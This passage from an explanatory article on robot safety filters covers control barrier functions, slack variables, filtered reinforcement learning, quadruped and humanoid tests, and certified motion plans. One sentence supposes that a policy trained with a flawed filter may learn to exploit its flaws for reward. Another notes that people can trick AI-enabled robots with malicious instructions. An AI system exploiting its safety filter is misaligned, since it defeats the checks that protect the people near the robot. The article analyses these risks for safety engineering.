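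### When no command satisfies the condition

The barrier proof assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. A function *h* is a valid barrier only if, at every state where *h* is at least zero, some command within the motors' limits satisfies the condition. For the function used above, full braking always satisfies it. The unlimited-horizon value function is also a valid barrier wherever it has a gradient, since the best control keeps it from falling.

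Many plausible functions fail this test. The simplest candidate is the gap itself, *h* = *g*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*, so no choice of acceleration can affect whether the condition holds at that moment. Another natural candidate keeps the robot at least half a second from the wall at its current speed:

*h* = *g* − 0.5*v*.

At the edge, the barrier condition requires *u* ≤ −2*v*. At 1.5 m/s the robot would have to brake at 3 m/s², but it can brake at only 1 m/s², so the candidate is valid only up to 0.5 m/s. Keeping 1.5 seconds away instead would make it valid up to 1.5 m/s, but the robot would then need a gap of 2.25 metres at that speed, twice its actual stopping distance.

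Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition for a large penalty. The program then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. Under the half-second rule, the robot 0.9 metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s has *h* = 0.15 and counts as safe. The program with slack returns full braking, and the robot still hits the wall at 0.67 m/s.

In some situations, no safety function would help. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), which tests a barrier filter on a robot arm, notes that the filter can guarantee avoidance only of obstacles moving up to a certain speed, and that no command can protect the arm's fixed base from something moving toward it. Similarly, a humanoid among many objects may be able to satisfy each collision limit on its own but not all of them at once. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (Chen, 2026) proposes a method for handling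 such conflicts and calls imperfect safety value functions "inevitable".

Learned functions are also only candidates until someone proves the condition at every state, and Derajić calls his functions candidates. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) write in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that learned barriers "only heuristically encourage safety".

### A quadruped on an oily floor

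Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built a filter for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A network predicts the value function for the surrounding obstacles from a laser scan. They trained it on grid solutions for 1,000 random scenes, using a model with only three state variables (two for position and one for heading). The model's control inputs are forward speed and turning rate, which a separate walking controller carries out. When the predicted value drops below a margin, a quadratic program with a slack variable changes the command as little as possible to keep the value from falling further.

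The filter also adjusts its disturbance bound while the robot walks. It compares the robot's position with the position the model predicts from the last two seconds of commands, so the bound grows on a slippery floor. A margin of 0.49 metres covers errors in the network, which overstated the true value by more than that in at most 1% of the validation data. Lowering this share to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 metres.

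The table shows results from 100 simulated runs per row. The speeds are averages over successful runs.

| Controller | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Speed without filter | Speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile learned policy | 25% | 9% | 2.10 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28% | 0% | 1.36 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80% | 8% | 1.70 m/s | 1.04 m/s |

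A filter with a poor model can make a robot less safe. When the filter ran without the disturbance estimate, the agile policy collided in 35% of runs, more often than with no filter at all.

Lin and colleagues tested five controllers on the real robot in a maze of walls and round obstacles, running each one ten times with the filter and ten times without it. The robot collided in 31 of the 50 runs without the filter and in one of the 50 with it. They then put an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle and repeated the tests. Collisions rose to 48 of 50 without the filter and nine of 50 with it. In three of the 100 filtered runs across both setups, the robot avoided a collision but ran out of time.

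This is a large improvement, but a collision rate of nearly one in five on the slippery floor is far from a guarantee. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to the real disturbance exceeding the estimated bound, which can happen especially just after the floor changes, and to errors by the network. The estimate also discards the most extreme fifth of recent measurements to keep the robot from becoming too cautious, but a worst-case proof would have to include them.

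The filter was too cautious to let the robot through narrow corridors, so Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49-metre margin and ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot.

### Learning with a filter in place

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward. At first the policy's commands are almost random, so training on a real robot can cause collisions. Provably safe reinforcement learning therefore puts a verified filter between the policy and the robot both during and after training, so that even the first attempts stay in the safe set.

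The policy may then come to depend on the filter. Suppose the braking robot receives a reward for approaching the wall quickly, and a switching filter stops it in time. A policy that always commands full acceleration receives the same reward as one that brakes at the right moment, because the filter turns both into the same motion. Designers can discourage this dependence by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of each correction.

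If the filter is added only after training, the policy has not been trained to account for it. *CBF-RL* (2025) argues that this can make the robot's behaviour needlessly conservative. The quadruped results are consistent with this: with the agile policy, the filter was active 59% of the time and speed fell by 42%. An older filter designed specifically for that policy was active only 3% of the time and barely reduced speed, but 20% of the runs with it ended in a collision. A low intervention rate can mean that the policy rarely needs correction, or that the filter misses dangerous states.

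*CBF-RL*, by contrast, uses the filter only in training. The filter corrects the policy's commands, and a reward encourages the policy to choose safer ones. Training converged faster, and a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. However, the proof covered only the filtered commands, so the trained robot still relies on an unverified network.

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined safety-aware training with a filter. They trained a robot arm to work with people by rewarding it for low contact forces. In simulation, the arm completed 87.7% of its tasks and had a safety violation rate of 0.2%. Training alone could not guarantee safety, so they added a barrier on the arm's kinetic energy for use on the real robot.

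### Humanoids

A humanoid has to protect its arms, legs and head as well as keep its balance. Yang, Li and Ames (2026) studied this problem in *PAC-MAN* by throwing balls at a G1 humanoid. In simulated training, each ball starts 2 to 3 metres away and reaches the robot in about 0.6 seconds. A throw counts as a success only if the ball touches no part of the body and the robot doesn't fall.

They compared two ways of using barriers. The simpler one rewards the policy during training for satisfying the barrier condition at whichever body part is closest to violating it. The stronger one corrects the joint speeds *w* that the policy asks for. For the most threatened point on the body, the barrier condition has the form *η*·*w* ≤ *b*, where *η* and *b* depend on the positions of the ball and the robot and on the ball's velocity. With only one such condition, the quadratic program has a simple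 solution:

corrected *w* = *w* − *η* max(0, *η*·*w* − *b*)/|*η*|².

The formula leaves safe commands alone and changes unsafe ones by the smallest possible amount. But it does not include motor limits, so the robot may be unable to move as fast as the correction requires.

In simulation, this stronger filter worked best when it received the ball's exact position and velocity. A real robot sees the ball only through its camera, so Yang and colleagues deployed the policy trained with the simpler reward and no filter. It succeeded on 95% of real throws, using only the robot's head camera and internal sensors. The result is impressive, but it is evidence about a trained policy and does not show that a filter can guarantee safety on a humanoid.

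Other humanoids do run filters while they move. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a predictive filter made a G1 turn side-on to an incoming ball so it didn't have to step as far out of the way. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) combined a learned running policy with a planner that enforces a barrier condition, and the robot dodged obstacles outdoors at about 2 m/s. Both are demonstrations and don't measure how often the filter fails.

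Many of these filters use a simplified model in which the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose such a filter limits the braking robot's speed in m/s to twice the gap in metres. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would start to slow down at a gap of 0.75 metres, but it needs 1.125 metres to stop. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this mismatch between the simplified model and the full dynamics, with tests on a humanoid with 33 joints.

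### Certifying the tracking instead of the planner

A filter usually checks one command at a time, but Nath, Yin and Chou check whole plans from generative motion planners, which are large networks that produce a path from inputs such as an image or a written instruction. These planners often have millions of parameters, far too many to verify directly, and they may produce paths that the robot cannot physically follow.

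Their method separates the path from the controller that follows it:

1. The planner generates a path, which the verifier treats as a fixed list of numbers.
2. A small neural network, with at most 100 neurons, steers the robot along the path.
3. A tool based on CROWN computes everywhere the robot could be, over a range of starting states and disturbances.
4. If these sets avoid every obstacle and end inside the goal region, the path goes into a library of certified plans.

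While running, the robot chooses from the library to imitate the original planner as closely as safety allows. The proof does not depend on the planner, so the planner can be a diffusion model, a vision-language model or anything else that produces paths. Nath and colleagues applied the method to a real wheeled robot and a simulated drone with 12 state variables.

Like FaSTrack, this method separates planning from tracking, but each certified set covers one path instead of every path the planner could choose, so it can be much tighter. However, the certificates hold only for the obstacles, starting states and disturbances assumed in advance. If someone puts a box on a certified path, the robot needs another plan from the library or a new proof. Like CLIPPER's proofs, these are in discrete time and need an extra margin.

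*New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* (Zewe, 2026) describes HardFlow, a newer algorithm from MIT that makes a pretrained generative model satisfy hard constraints without retraining. Even if a planned path satisfies its constraints, the robot may not follow it closely.

### Does a filter put a floor under any policy?

Weekly and Bayen make the strongest claim for filters. They write that a filter based on a backward reachable tube gives a robot "a deterministic floor of behaviour" that the learned policy does not have to provide.

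The claim's logic is sound, and some of the evidence is encouraging. When a person repeatedly tried to drive the quadruped into a pillar, the filter made it veer away each time. Filters can also supervise much larger policies. In *VLPSA* (2026), a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (the same kind of policy as OpenVLA) picked up a banana from a cluttered table without a filter, but hit several objects on the way. With a barrier filter, it completed the task twice among moving obstacles, though two runs are very few.

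But the quadruped results show that safety still depends on the policy in practice. With the same filter and walking controller, the planner that avoids obstacles never collided in simulation, while the one that ignores them collided in 8% of runs. If the filter kept the robot safe under any policy, neither planner would have collided. An imperfect filter classifies some unsafe states as safe, and a policy that keeps heading for obstacles will reach those states more often. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since a policy trained with a flawed filter may learn to exploit the flaws when that increases its reward.

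The proof also has to cover whatever carries out the filter's commands. The quadruped's filter can command the robot to slow down and turn, but a walking controller, in some cases a neural network, decides how the legs move. If the robot slips or the network responds badly to an unusual command, the filter's command has little effect. The three-variable model treats all of this as a disturbance, so the proof still depends on the unverified network through an assumed bound on its errors.

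Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) write that barrier guarantees are valid only with perfect knowledge of the model, which is impossible on real hardware. That requirement is too strict when the model's error has a known bound, as the wet-floor example shows, though such a bound is hard to establish.

Sensing is often the weakest part, because a filter can respond only to obstacles included in the information it receives. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares where several recent systems get their obstacle information. One humanoid filter gets it from a separate headset, and another assumes that the shape of the surroundings is already known.

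Finally, engineers have to compute the safe set. The G1 in the dodgeball experiments has 29 controlled joints, whose angles and speeds alone make 58 state variables. Grid-based methods can handle only about a tenth as many, so engineers have to choose between a simplified model, a learned approximation and a hand-designed barrier. Each needs its own argument for why it is safe on the real robot.

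Agility Robotics has faced the same problem with its humanoid Digit. It added a separate safety computer that steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, this was "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" working around the robot.

### Harms that are not collisions

Even a perfect filter prevents only the failures described in its failure set. In Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026), an imagined care-home resident asks a humanoid to run a "nice and toasty" bath, and another wants water for her pills. If the failure set covers only collisions, the robot could still scald the first resident or bring the second someone else's medicine.

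Engineers can extend the failure set to some of these harms. Mulkana and colleagues' energy barrier limits how hard an arm can hit someone, and a robot with a thermometer could be programmed not to fill a bath with water above a set temperature. Each rule needs a measurable quantity, a limit on it and a model of how the robot's actions affect it. A rule about medicine would require data on which pills belong to whom, what the doctor prescribed and what the resident has already taken, which the equations of motion don't include.

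Contact also causes a problem when the task requires it. The humanoid that operates electrical switches has to touch one, so its filter stops treating the switch the operator selects as an obstacle. The filter can keep the robot's hand away from everything else, but it cannot check whether the operator has chosen the right switch.

People can also deliberately trick a robot into doing harm. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that AI-enabled robots therefore need several layers of context-aware safeguards. A collision filter could be one layer. It would stop a robot from following a malicious instruction to drive into a person, but not from carrying something dangerous to them along a collision-free path.
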